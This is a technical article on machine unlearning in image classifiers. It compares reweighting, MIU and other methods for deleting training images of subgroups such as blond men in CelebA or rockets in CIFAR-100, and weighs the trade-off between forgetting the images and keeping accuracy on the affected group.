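$$m_g\,p_g=\frac{n_g}{N},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_g=\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{n_g}{m_g}.$$

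The second factor is the weight $\alpha_g=n_g/m_g$, the group's original size divided by its remaining size. The probabilities add up to one because summing $m_g p_g$ over the groups gives $N/N$.

Suppose a training set of 10,000 images includes 500 of blond men, and 250 of those are deleted. Each remaining image of a blond man gets a weight of $500/250=2$, and every other image keeps a weight of 1. Without the weights, blond men would make up 250 of 9,750 images, or 2.6%. With them, the total weight is $250\times2+9{,}500\times1=10{,}000$, of which blond men have 500, or 5%, the same share as before the deletion.

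In terms of the loss, reweighted training minimises

$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,L_g(\theta),$$

which gives each group the influence it had originally. The average $L_g$ now comes from 250 photographs instead of 500, though, and drawing each one twice as often does not replace the variety of the lost ones. For an unlearning ratio $r$ in a single group, the weight is $1/(1-r)$, so it reaches 10 when the owner deletes nine images in ten. If the owner deletes the whole group, $m_g$ is zero and no weight exists.

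The idea adapts a method from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), in which Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found that balancing the groups, by reweighting images or discarding some, works as well as much more elaborate training methods. De Min and colleagues restore the groups' original shares instead of making them equal, because equal shares would raise the accuracy of small groups above its original level, and they aim to keep it there.

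Retraining with these weights still counts as exact unlearning, because the new model never trains on a deleted photograph. The model does depend on how many blond men asked for deletion, because the weights are calculated using the original count. By the strict definition of Golatkar and colleagues, this is a trace of the forget set, but a single count reveals very little about any one person. A more practical obstacle is the need for a group label on every training image, which De Min and colleagues name as a limitation. A company that has never recorded the gender of the people in its photographs would first have to work it out.

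### Exact unlearning at a ratio of 0.5

De Min and colleagues used three image datasets and deleted half of one group's training images from each: blond men in CelebA, waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, and African Americans aged 20 to 29 in FairFace, a face dataset on which the model predicts an age band. Every model started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and each retraining ran for 30 epochs. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs. "Group" means test images of the group whose training images were partly deleted, and "all" means the whole test set.

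| Dataset | Test images | Original | Retrained | Retrained, reweighting | Retrained, group-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Group | 40.6 | 34.4 | 41.3 | 63.1 |
| CelebA | All | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| Waterbirds | Group | 56.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 | 83.1 |
| Waterbirds | All | 87.7 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 91.6 |
| FairFace | Group | 71.2 | 58.7 | 69.6 | 57.4 |
| FairFace | All | 57.2 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 51.4 |

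Reweighting recovers all of the lost group accuracy on CelebA and most of it on FairFace, but only about a third on Waterbirds, where 28 waterbirds on land remain and results vary by six points between runs. At a ratio of 0.9, six remain, each with a weight of about nine, and reweighting raises the retrained model's group accuracy from 41.7% to 43.0%, compared with 55.9% originally. De Min and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the network sees the same few pictures so often that it memorises them. Reweighting works when a group has lost much of its share but still has a good number of images.

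Group-DRO does far better than the original model on two of the datasets, but De Min and colleagues reject it for two reasons. It loses 5.8 points of overall accuracy on FairFace, which has many groups to balance. Retraining with it also raises accuracy on the deleted photographs, from 41.9% to 67.4% on CelebA. If that higher figure were the target and an approximate method reached it, an observer could hardly tell whether the model had forgotten the photographs.

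That is a sensible reason not to use group-DRO as a reference, but a weaker reason not to use it at all. Retraining with group-DRO is also exact unlearning, so its 67.4% cannot come from anything it learned from the deleted photographs. An owner who can retrain, and whose original model misjudged most blond men, would probably prefer 63.1% to returning to about 41%. Careful tuning might improve the result further, since Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.9% on the worst CelebA group with a larger network and a search over penalties and stopping times. Requiring unlearning to preserve the original accuracy is a sensible way to isolate the effect of deletion, but it also keeps the original model's unfairness.

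### MIU, a method without retraining

De Min and colleagues propose Mutual Information-aware Machine Unlearning (MIU) for owners who cannot retrain. It adjusts the existing weights to minimise a sum of three terms, two of which use mutual information.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $Z$ be the features that the network computes from an image, meaning the list of numbers it passes to its final layer, and let $G$ be the image's group. *Adversarial Orthogonal Regression* (2019) gives the standard definition as a KL divergence, which here reads

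$$I(Z;G)=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Z,G)\;\|\;P(Z)\,P(G)\big)=H(G)-H(G\mid Z).$$

The first form compares how features and groups occur together with how they would if they were independent. The second measures how much seeing the features reduces uncertainty about the group. With two equally common groups, the result is $\log 2\approx0.69$ if the features always identify the group and zero if they provide no information about it.

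Nobody can calculate this directly for the features of a deep network, so MIU estimates it with a small second network, $T$. This network takes features and a group and returns a score. The estimate is

$$M(D)=\mathbb{E}\big[T(z,g)\big]-\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{T(z,\bar g)}\big],$$

where $g$ is the image's own group and $\bar g$ is the group of another image drawn at random. Training adjusts $T$ to make $M$ as large as possible, which means high scores for true pairs and low scores for mismatched ones. If the features contain no information about the group, $T$ cannot tell the pairs apart and $M$ stays near zero.

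The **retaining term** is ordinary cross-entropy loss on the retain set, with the reweighted sampling described above. It keeps the classifier working.

The **unlearning term** is $M(D_f)$. MIU changes the network until $T$ can no longer match the features of a deleted image to its group. A group combines a label and an attribute, so this should remove both "blond" and "male" from the features of those photographs. De Min and colleagues prove that lowering the mutual information amounts to raising the loss of a classifier that predicts the group. The attribute is included to protect the men who remain. Raising the loss on the label alone would train the network to classify these particular men as not blond, which presumably strengthens its tendency to classify men as dark-haired.

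Some independent evidence suggests that unlearning can act on such shortcuts. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) raised the loss on a whole class whose images nearly always shared the same background or other cue. The features lost information about the cue, and accuracy on the class's atypical images rose, even though the model was meant to forget that class. However, most of the forgotten images fitted the shortcut, whereas images of blond men contradict theirs, so the effect on blond men could be the opposite.

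The unlearning term reduces an estimate of mutual information. With enough data, this estimate is a lower bound on the true value (*Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces*, 2022), so reducing it does not guarantee that the true mutual information also falls.

The other, more basic weakness is that every deleted image in the main experiments belongs to the same group, so the mutual information between features and group within the forget set is zero before unlearning starts. MIU has something to minimise only because its published pseudocode departs from the formula. The pseudocode trains $T$ on the whole training set and pairs each deleted image with a group picked at random from all the groups. It therefore lowers the degree to which an image's features point to its own group more than to the others. That is a reasonable objective and fits the proof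 about the group classifier, but it is not the mutual information of the forget set.

The **calibration term** guards against side effects on other groups:

$$L_c=\big(M(\omega(D_r);\theta)-M(\omega(D_r);\theta_o)\big)^2,$$

where $\omega(D_r)$ is the reweighted retain set. It keeps the features of the retained images about as informative about their groups as they were in the original model. Such side effects can be large. Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, blocked the answer "young woman" in a classifier that sorts CelebA faces into young and old women and men. They used three versions of CLIP and deleted no training data. Accuracy on old women rose by 61 to 71 points, because the classifier had mistaken most of them for young women, while accuracy on young men rose by less than one point. The change went to the group whose features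 were most similar. (Haruna and colleagues count this gain as redistributed bias, since their score treats gains and losses alike.) The calibration term controls only one number for the whole retain set, though, and two models can agree on that number while making their mistakes in different groups.

The three terms combine as

$$L_r(\omega(D_r))+M(D_f)+\lambda L_c,$$

where $L_r$ is the retaining term and $\lambda$ is between 1 and 10. MIU runs for ten passes, or epochs, and each of them has up to three steps:

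1. Update $T$ on the current features, with 100 small changes in the first epoch and 10 in each later one.
2. In the first five epochs only, go through the forget set and lower the unlearning term.
3. Go through the reweighted retain set and lower the retaining and calibration terms together.

Estimating the mutual information makes unlearning take about 1.8 times as long on the small Waterbirds dataset and 1.03 times as long on the other two.

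### How MIU compares with other methods

De Min and colleagues compared MIU with three methods that don't use group information. L1-sparse continues training on the retain set with a penalty that drives many weights towards zero. SalUn assigns random labels to the forget set and updates only the half of the weights that matter most to that set. SCRUB, from Kurmanji and colleagues, pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. They ran each method with ordinary sampling and with reweighting. The table shows percent accuracy on test images of the affected group at a ratio of 0.5.

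| Method | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, reweighted | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, reweighted | FairFace, ordinary | FairFace, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIU | 36.3 | 41.3 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| SCRUB | 35.9 | 43.0 | 41.7 | 44.3 | 61.3 | 70.2 |
| SalUn | 30.6 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 39.0 | 60.3 | 63.7 |
| L1-sparse | 30.4 | 34.8 | 48.8 | 53.7 | 69.4 | 67.0 |

With reweighting, MIU is the only method within three points of the original model on all three datasets. SCRUB nearly equals it on FairFace and comes close on CelebA but loses 12 points on Waterbirds. SalUn's 41.1% on CelebA is comparable to MIU's figure, but SalUn's result varies by almost ten points between runs.

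Reweighting accounts for much of this. On CelebA, it adds 4 to 11 points to every method, while MIU and SCRUB differ by less than two. De Min and colleagues also added MIU's components one at a time. With only the retaining and unlearning terms, group accuracy on CelebA was 35.4%. The calibration term raised it to 36.3%, and reweighting then raised it to 41.3%. Calibration contributed more on FairFace, raising group accuracy from 59.2% to 66.1%, and reweighting then raised it to 70.3%. Every published combination includes the unlearning term, so the results do not show how much more MIU forgets than a model would from ten epochs of further training on the retain set.

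MIU's advantage also shrinks as requests come from more groups. When De Min and colleagues deleted half the images of nine FairFace groups, plain retraining cut accuracy on those groups from 72.5% to 60.4%. Reweighted retraining kept it at 71.8%, and MIU with reweighting kept it at 70.3%. With 25 groups, the original model scored 62.2%, reweighted retraining 60.5%, and MIU 57.6%, below SCRUB's 63.7%.

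De Min and colleagues rank unlearning methods by how closely the resulting model matches one retrained with reweighting. They compare the two models on six measurements: accuracy on the retain set, the forget set, the whole test set and the affected group, fairness between groups, and the result of a membership inference attack. The score is 100 minus the average difference. MIU scores 99.0 on CelebA, 96.9 on Waterbirds and 98.7 on FairFace, while SCRUB scores 98.6, 94.5 and 98.7.

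This score measures closeness to the reweighted model, which differs from the stated aim when reweighting fails to restore the group's accuracy. At a ratio of 0.9 on FairFace, the original model scores 69.0% on the affected group, but the model retrained with reweighting scores only 53.9%. L1-sparse with reweighting scores 69.8%, almost exactly what the definition requires, yet it gets the lowest average score, 91.9. That low score may still be fair, because L1-sparse also classifies 74.5% of the deleted images correctly, against 53.6% for the reweighted model, so it may not have forgotten them. An owner should read group accuracy and forget accuracy separately, because the average penalizes a method both for failing to forget and for preserving group accuracy that the reweighted model lost.

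### Whether the deleted images now score like unseen ones

On CelebA, the original model classified 41.9% of the deleted photographs correctly, compared with 43.2% after MIU with reweighting. One could object that the model has forgotten nothing, since it does no worse on these photographs.

De Min and colleagues reply that forget accuracy should be compared with accuracy on test images from the same group, which the model has never trained on. MIU scores 41.3% on those. If the model is about as accurate on the deleted photographs as on unseen ones, it is treating them as unseen, and high forget accuracy only means that it classifies the whole group well. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because training on an image usually makes the model more accurate on that image than on similar new ones. Successful unlearning should remove that extra accuracy.

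The reply can be tested against their published figures. For a ratio of 0.5, the table gives accuracy on the deleted images minus accuracy on test images of the same group, in percentage points.

| Model | CelebA | Waterbirds | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.3 | +27.9 | +7.8 |
| Retrained, reweighting | −1.6 | +7.9 | −0.3 |
| MIU, reweighting | +1.9 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| MIU, ordinary sampling | 0.0 | −0.2 | +8.6 |
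| SCRUB, reweighting | +0.5 | +22.4 | +3.2 |
| SalUn, reweighting | +1.8 | +8.6 | +6.1 |
| L1-sparse, reweighting | +2.5 | +10.6 | +5.9 |

On CelebA, the comparison can't distinguish a model that has forgotten from one that hasn't. The original model was trained on the deleted photographs, but its surplus is only 1.3 points, so it would pass the test without any unlearning. De Min and colleagues notice the similarity and explain that the model generalises well within the group. Their explanation answers the objection that high accuracy proves a failure to forget, but accuracy still provides no evidence that MIU forgot anything.

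Waterbirds is a real test because the original model's surplus is 27.9 points. MIU nearly eliminates it, while SCRUB leaves most of it. But the forget set has only 28 images, so each one changes accuracy by 3.6 points, and MIU's forget accuracy varies by almost 15 points between runs. The reweighted model never trained on these images but still has a surplus of 7.9 points, which can only come from chance or from the images being a little easier than the test images. An approximate method should therefore aim to match the reweighted model's surplus on the same images rather than zero.

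The FairFace results are the most useful, and they are mixed. With reweighting, MIU's surplus falls from 7.8 points to 1.3, close to the reweighted model's. With ordinary sampling it is 8.6, no smaller than the original model's. De Min and colleagues attribute MIU's high forget accuracy there to the calibration term, which restores the group's accuracy, rather than to poor unlearning. But a general recovery of the group should raise accuracy on deleted and unseen images about equally, and adding the term raised it by 11.6 points on the deleted images and only 6.9 on unseen images of the group.

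The reply fails more clearly when the owner deletes only a tenth of the group. MIU with reweighting then classifies 82.3% of the deleted FairFace images correctly and 71.2% of the unseen ones. This gap of 11.1 points is larger than both the original model's 7.6 and the reweighted model's 0.9. Small requests are probably the most common in practice. For this one, MIU preserved the group's accuracy, but there is no sign in the accuracy figures that it forgot the images.

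## One deletion judged by both goals

Rockets are a subclass of "vehicles 2", but they can also be treated as a group. A group is a pair of a label and an attribute, and an owner may choose any attribute, including the subclass itself. The 500 rocket images then form the group $g=(\text{vehicles 2},\ \text{rocket})$. An owner can delete the same files under either goal, so no one can tell from the forget set which goal applies. The goals differ in how accurately the altered model should label new photographs of rockets.

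### The distance between the two targets

Under both goals, the owner wants to remove the influence of the deleted images. The target accuracy on the group's test images is the retrained model's, $\mathrm{Acc}_g(\theta_r)$, in subclass unlearning, but the original model's, $\mathrm{Acc}_g(\theta_o)$, in group-robust unlearning.

The choice between the two targets matters more when the difference between them, $\Delta_g=\mathrm{Acc}_g(\theta_o)-\mathrm{Acc}_g(\theta_r)$, is larger. For Foster and colleagues' ResNet-18, $\Delta_g$ is about 69 points for rockets, 62 for mushrooms and 50 for lamps, but only 7 for babies and 5 for sea. An unlearned model that scores 94% on sea is within three points of both targets, so the owner hardly has to choose. For rockets, any score is at least 34 points from one of the targets.

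One difference between rockets and the groups in face datasets is that rockets appear under only one label, so once they are deleted, the model can't learn anything about rockets from the remaining training images. Men in CelebA can have blond or dark hair, so deleting every blond man would still leave men and blond people in the data. This may not help much, because every remaining man would be dark-haired, and the model could treat "male" as certain evidence for "dark".

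The owner also has to pick the right attribute. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 models on four datasets, dividing the same images into groups in different ways. Correcting for some of these groupings gave worse results than ordinary training. They based their set-up on a chest X-ray classifier that worked better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Later work traced the difference to chest drains and ECG wires, which the model treated as signs of disease and which men and women had in different proportions. Similarly, if most of the deleted rocket photographs show launches, giving the remaining rockets more weight restores the share of rockets in the data but leaves launches rare. The owner should define the group by what the deleted images have in common.

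### Deleting 50%, 90% and 100% of the rockets

The table shows one deletion request at increasing sizes. The weight that reweighting gives each remaining rocket is $\alpha_g=n_g/m_g$, the original number of rockets divided by the number remaining. The accuracies come from Foster and colleagues' ResNet-18, which they retrained only with all rockets removed.

| Rockets deleted | Rockets left | Share of "vehicles 2" images | Weight | Retrained model's accuracy | Original model's accuracy |
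|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 11.1% | 2 | Not measured | 79.3% |
| 90% | 50 | 2.4% | 10 | Not measured | 79.3% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | None | 10.7% | 79.3% |

**At 50%**, the retrained model still learns from 250 rockets. As Foster and colleagues point out, it can use what it learned from them to classify a deleted rocket correctly. The owner is keeping half the rockets, so it makes no sense to ask for a model that behaves as if it had never seen one. A method that pushed rocket accuracy towards 10% would destroy knowledge from images nobody asked to delete. An owner who wants that result should put the other 250 rockets in the forget set too.

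The targets are probably fairly close at this stage. When De Min and colleagues deleted half of a group, reweighting recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost on that group on CelebA and FairFace.

At 90% deletion, the two targets differ more and reweighting is less effective. On FairFace, reweighting raised the retrained model's accuracy on the affected group from 37.1% to 53.9%, recovering about half of the loss. On CelebA it recovered about two thirds. The fifty remaining rockets are fewer than the blond men who remained in that CelebA test, so the network would be more likely to memorise them. An owner with a group-robust goal would probably fall short of 79.3%.

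**At 100%**, reweighting fails altogether. It has to choose a sampling probability $p_g$ that gives the remaining rockets their original 1% share of the training data:

$$m_g\,p_g=\frac{n_g}{N}\quad\text{becomes}\quad 0\cdot p_g=\frac{500}{50{,}000}=0.01.$$

No value of $p_g$ satisfies this, and solving for the weight means dividing 500 by zero. A better formula would not help, because the group has no images to sample. If the owner leaves the empty group out, every other image keeps a weight of 1 and the procedure becomes ordinary retraining, which gives 10.7%.

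Other group-robust methods have the same problem. Group-DRO gives more weight to the group with the highest training loss, but a group without images has no training loss. MIU, the approximate method of De Min and colleagues, protects accuracy through terms that it calculates on the retained images. Those images include no rockets, so the terms cannot reflect a drop in accuracy on rockets. De Min and colleagues delete at most 90% of a group's images in their experiments.

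### Keeping the accuracy when no images are left

If a model still labels 79% of new rockets correctly after the deletion, most of that accuracy must come from the deleted images or a new source, because the siblings account for only about 11% with this network and training procedure.

An approximate method can preserve accuracy by failing to unlearn. Foster and colleagues tested UNSIR, which uses noise to disrupt what the model learned from the forget set and then repairs its performance on the remaining data. After UNSIR had supposedly removed the rockets, their ResNet-18 still labelled 59.2% of rockets "vehicles 2". That is a good result for group-robust unlearning, but a membership inference attack still identified 33.5% of the deleted rockets as training images, compared with 3.9% for the retrained model and 89.4% for the original. Much of the preserved accuracy therefore probably came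 from the images the owner wanted to remove, and such a model meets neither goal.

A sounder option is to use new photographs. The owner could collect 500 other pictures of rockets from people who agree to their use, and retrain with them. The deleted files would have no influence on the new model, and accuracy on rockets should return to roughly its old level. This is exact unlearning of the old images and meets the group-robust goal, but it is not subclass unlearning, because the new model has still trained on rockets.

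Pretraining is a less dependable source. Chundawat and colleagues started from pretrained weights, yet their retrained networks labelled only 3% and 9% of rockets "vehicles 2". A pretrained network may well recognise a rocket's shape, but nothing in the retain set indicates that rockets belong with tractors and lawn mowers. With a model such as CLIP, which matches images with text, the owner could supply that link by adding the description "a photo of a rocket" and counting a match as "vehicles 2". This would probably work without any of the deleted photographs, but only because CLIP had learned about rockets from other pictures, so again the owner would not have unlearned the subclass.

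Replacing the 500 photographs solves the problem if the owner objected to those particular images, but brings it back if the owner objected to having rockets under "vehicles 2" at all.

### A CelebA test with older women

In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the choice of goal has obvious consequences for people. They trained a Vision Transformer on CelebA to sort faces into four classes by sex and whether the person is smiling. From one class of women, they removed those who were neither young nor wearing glasses. The siblings were the other women in that class, who were young, wore glasses or both. They describe the women in this class as not smiling in their text but as smiling in the caption to their results.

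Their method lowered accuracy on test images of the removed subclass, the forget accuracy, from 81.4% to 25.5%. They count this as a success because they aim for the lowest forget accuracy possible. By the group-robust standard it is a serious harm, because the classifier now gets the sex or the expression wrong for about three in four older women without glasses.

The table shows the results of several methods on the same task, in percent. "Gradient ascent" means training the model to increase its loss on the forget set, and "fine-tuning" means training it further on the retain set.

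| Method | Removed images | New images of the same kind | Siblings, test | Other classes, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.9 | 81.4 | 89.9 | 90.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1.9 | 25.5 | 75.1 | 92.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.2 |
| Foster and colleagues | 23.1 | 23.2 | 44.5 | 80.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.2 | 67.6 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| SCRUB | 80.7 | 71.1 | 89.2 | 90.6 |
| L1-sparse | 76.0 | 75.3 | 91.9 | 89.5 |

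Cheng and colleagues say the last three methods achieve only modest forgetting. For a group-robust request, L1-sparse would be the best of them all. It keeps accuracy on new images of older women within about six points of the original, with no loss of accuracy on the sibling subclasses. It also scores almost the same on the removed images as on new ones of the same kind, though that alone is weak evidence of forgetting.

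The result is harder to judge against a retrained model, because Cheng and colleagues published retrained models only for other datasets. A model retrained without aquarium fish still labelled 38.4% of the removed training images "fish", and one retrained without dogs still labelled 62.8% of the removed images "mammals". Their own method labelled 0% of the removed images this way in both cases. In CelebA, the siblings are women with the same expression, so a retrained model would presumably classify most of the older women correctly too. If so, 25.5% is far too low for subclass unlearning as well.

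The first two columns of the table support this. After Cheng and colleagues' method, the model classifies 1.9% of the removed images correctly, but 25.5% of new images of the same kind. A model that had trained on neither would score about the same on both. Someone who had a photograph could use this gap to guess whether it was in the forget set.

Cheng and colleagues chose this test because the removed and kept faces are so alike, which makes the sibling subclasses hard to protect. But it is hard to think of a real request that passing it would satisfy. Women who withdrew their photographs would want the company to stop using them, and would hardly want its software to start misjudging other women of their age.

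### Forgetting young women in CLIP

In their study of bias redistribution, Haruna and colleagues used a CLIP classifier that compares a face with four descriptions, such as "a photo of a young woman", and picks the closest. They tried three ways of making it forget young women, with different effects on the kept groups:

- Prompt Erasure deletes the description of a young woman.
- Prompt Reweighting also deletes it, but first blends it into the other three descriptions, mostly into the most similar ones.
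- Refusal Vector leaves the descriptions in place and removes from every image the feature direction that best separates young women from everyone else.

The table shows the change in accuracy for each group, in percentage points, for the smallest of the three CLIP models. The redistribution score is the average absolute change in accuracy across the three kept groups.

| Method | Young women | Young men | Old women | Old men | Redistribution score |
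|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Erasure | −98.8 | +0.9 | +71.2 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| Prompt Reweighting | −98.8 | −14.1 | +70.0 | +28.8 | 37.6 |
| Refusal Vector | −34.5 | −29.9 | +0.1 | −34.5 | 21.5 |

Haruna and colleagues treat a lower score as better, which favours Refusal Vector here. But that method lowered results for men of both ages by about 30 points or more and helped no group, while Prompt Erasure harmed none of the kept groups.

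Their other fairness measure, the demographic parity gap, is misleading too. It is the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy, and Prompt Erasure raised it from 0.73 to 0.97. Once accuracy on young women is zero, the gap equals the highest accuracy among the remaining groups. It rose because accuracy on old women went from about 26% to 97%.

The clearest harm to a kept group came from Prompt Reweighting, which lowered accuracy on young men by 14 to 26 points, depending on the CLIP model. This loss is not visible in the average accuracy over the kept groups, which rose by at least 20 points in all three models.

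These results apply only partly to subclass unlearning. "Young woman" was one of the four possible answers, so deleting it was closer to deleting a whole class. Old women gained because a competing answer disappeared, whereas "vehicles 2" remains a possible answer after rockets are deleted. Haruna and colleagues deleted no training data, so there is no retrained model to compare with. Their way of predicting side effects may be more widely useful. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, the average features of young women had a similarity of 0.945 to those of old women and 0.885 to those of young men. A model's owner can calculate these similarities before a deletion to see which of the kept groups to watch.

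### Deletions from minority groups

The CLIP study had no deletion requests, but Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024) simulated them in *Fair Machine Unlearning*. They tested three cases: deleting records at random, only from a racial minority, and only from the majority. They used logistic regression on three tables of personal data: COMPAS (predicting whether defendants reoffend), Adult (predicting income) and a survey of high school students.

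Their measure of fairness is equalised odds. A model satisfies it if, among people with the same true outcome, the chance of a positive prediction is the same in both groups. To encourage this, they add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{fair}}=\left(\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in P}(f_i-f_j)}{n_a\,n_b}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the sizes of the two groups, and $f_i$ is the model's score for person $i$. The set $P$ contains every pair of people, one from each group, who have the same true outcome. The penalty grows if one group's scores are higher on average across these pairs.

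The pairs make unlearning harder because deleting one person changes every pair they belong to. Most methods with a mathematical guarantee assume that the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per person, so that deleting someone removes only one term. Oesterling and colleagues use the slope and curvature of the loss to correct for all the affected pairs in a single step. They also add random noise to the training loss, which lets them prove that the result is statistically hard to distinguish from retraining.

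The target here is a model retrained with the fairness penalty, and this model differs from both the original and one retrained without the penalty. It does not guarantee that a group keeps its accuracy, since error rates can also become equal if accuracy falls for the better-served group.

When the deletions came from the minority, the method stayed very close to fair retraining on COMPAS and the student survey and was fairer than most of the alternatives. More surprisingly, models trained on Adult without the penalty became fairer as minority records were deleted. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that this can happen when the deleted records are outliers. Because a skewed deletion does not always hurt the group it comes from, an owner has to measure the effect.

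Adult also comes close to the 100% case. The minority makes up about 10% of the data, so deleting 10% of all records from that group removes nearly all of it. Performance fell drastically, and the fair models' results varied widely between runs. The penalty divides by the size of each group, so it fails when a group is empty, for the same reason reweighting does.

Oesterling and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If deletions make a model worse for a group, more of its members may ask for their data to be deleted, which makes the model worse again. The researchers did not observe such a loop, but it would push a group from 50% deleted towards 100%. It could also weaken privacy, because requests would depend on earlier deletions and model updates. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* notes that standard definitions of unlearning give no privacy guarantee in that case.

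### Where the goals agree

Under either goal, accuracy on the groups that stay should not suffer. The target for these groups is nearly the same whether it comes from the original model or the retrained one. When Foster and colleagues retrained without rockets, accuracy on the retained subclasses fell by only one point, from 82.5% to 81.5%. Siblings need not lose any accuracy. In Cheng and colleagues' retrained models, test accuracy on the other fish rose from 80.0% to 83.9%, and accuracy on the other mammals rose by less than a point. The 15 points that the siblings lost in the CelebA test are therefore a fault under either goal.

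The questions below help identify the goal behind a request. If the answers point to different goals, the owner should settle the last question before anyone changes the model.

| Question | Points to subclass unlearning | Points to group-robust unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| What is the objection to? | The whole kind of image | Particular images |
| Will training images of that kind remain? | No | Yes, enough to learn from |
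| Would the owner accept new images of that kind as replacements? | No | Yes |
| Will the classifier go on judging people or things of that kind? | Rarely, or errors matter little | Yes, and errors would do harm |
| Which accuracy on new images of that kind is right? | The retrained model's | The original model's |

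## Selecting the images and fine-tuning the model

An approximate method acts on whatever images the owner puts in the forget set, so the owner first has to find the rockets among 2,500 images labeled only "vehicles 2". The simplest way to unlearn the set is then to continue training the existing model with a different loss function. Foster and colleagues scored four methods of this kind on the same five subclasses, and no single method came closest to the retrained model on all five.

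### Finding the rockets

A person who withdraws their own photographs can usually identify them. To find a whole subclass in a small collection, annotators can look through every image in the superclass. In a large collection, the owner might use a model such as CLIP to search for "a photo of a rocket" and have people check the results.

The owner will probably miss some images either way. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, expect users or a company's own examiners to identify only some of the images that should be removed. The owner can estimate how many are left by checking a random sample. If they inspect 300 of the remaining "vehicles 2" images and find no rockets, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the remaining images are rockets, which here means at most about 20.

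A search can also return images from outside the target subclass. Zhu and colleagues set this case aside as impractical, but an automatic search could easily include a few tanks. These images are then missing from the siblings' training data, and several of the methods below would also train the model to misclassify them.

### What missed images do

Zhu and colleagues separate three things that earlier work had treated as one: the labels the model predicts, the images somebody has identified, and the concept the model should forget. In their main CIFAR-100 tests, the identified images always show boys and girls. The concept to forget is either boys and girls or all people, and the ResNet-18 predicts either the 100 classes or the 20 superclasses. Subclass unlearning, which they call "model mismatch", is the case where the model predicts superclasses and should forget only boys and girls.

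The table gives the percentage of all the concept's training images that keep their old label. Fine-tuning here uses all the unidentified images, and gradient ascent uses the identified ones.

| Model predicts | To be forgotten | Retrained | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | Boys and girls | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 20 superclasses | Boys and girls | 88.2 | 95.5 | 8.1 |
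| 100 classes | All people | 0.0 | 58.6 | 22.1 |
| 20 superclasses | All people | 0.0 | 90.8 | 7.0 |

The effect of missed images is clearest when the model predicts 100 classes and should forget all people. Babies, men and women make up 60% of the images of people, and nobody identified them. After fine-tuning, the model still classified 58.6% of all images of people correctly, about what one would expect if it had forgotten nearly every identified image and almost none of the others. Missed images stay in the training data with their old labels, so any method that uses the retain set trains the model on them again.

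Missed rockets would probably matter more than missed boys. From the sibling subclasses alone, a retrained model learns to label most boys "people" but only about 11% of rockets "vehicles 2". A few dozen missed rockets could raise that figure considerably. Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one would not reveal the mistake, because the owner would retrain on the same missed rockets.

Zhu and colleagues propose a way to find missed images with the model itself. Their method, TARget-aware Forgetting (TARF), begins with gradient ascent on the identified images and measures how much the loss on every other image changes:

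$$I(x,y)=\big|\ell(f_{\theta_o}(x),y)-\ell(f_{\theta_t}(x),y)\big|,$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $f_\theta(x)$ is the output of the model with weights $\theta$, and $\theta_t$ are the weights after a short period of ascent. The loss changes most on images whose internal features resemble those of the forget set, and TARF leaves these out of the retain set. On the two tasks where the model should forget all people, this brought accuracy down to 0.3% and 0.0%.

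The main version of TARF ranks whole classes rather than single images, so it needs the fine labels that a real owner may lack. It also assumes the owner knows how many classes are missing. Even then, it failed to find the right classes for some concepts. Zhu and colleagues mention "fish" and "aquatic mammals", whose images are hard to separate.

The ranking is also less reliable for a subclass. In a model that predicts superclasses, gradient ascent on some of the rockets would also raise the loss on tanks and tractors, so a large change in loss does not distinguish a missed rocket from an image of a sibling subclass. An owner could use the ranking to decide which images a person should check first, but not which to delete.

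### When deleting part of a subpopulation may be enough

Deleting some of the unwanted images may still be useful if deleting all of them is impractical. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, study which samples to delete. They treat the unwanted data as samples from a distribution $P_u$ and the data to keep as samples from $P_k$. The distribution of the edited dataset, $P_e$, should be easy to tell apart from $P_u$ and hard to tell apart from $P_k$.

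They define "easy" and "hard" through a statistical test that receives one sample and has to decide whether it came from $P$ or $Q$. If $\varphi(x)$ is the probability that the test answers "$Q$", the trade-off function is

$$T(P,Q)(a)=\inf_{\varphi}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[1-\varphi]:\ \mathbb{E}_P[\varphi]\le a\big\}.$$

This is the smallest achievable chance of missing $Q$ when the chance of a false alarm is at most $a$. A lower curve means that the two distributions are easier to tell apart. The owner chooses two reference curves, $f_d$ and $f_c$, and requires

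$$T(P_e,P_u)\le f_d\qquad\text{and}\qquad T(P_e,P_k)\ge f_c.$$

Pandey and Kulkarni work out which combinations are possible for Gaussian, Poisson and some other distribution families. They compare deleting unwanted samples at random with deleting selected ones. Both strategies fall short of the theoretical best, but selection comes closer for one-dimensional Gaussians that are far apart. They assume that the owner has already identified the unwanted samples, so the framework can help choose which known rocket images to delete, but it can't help find them.

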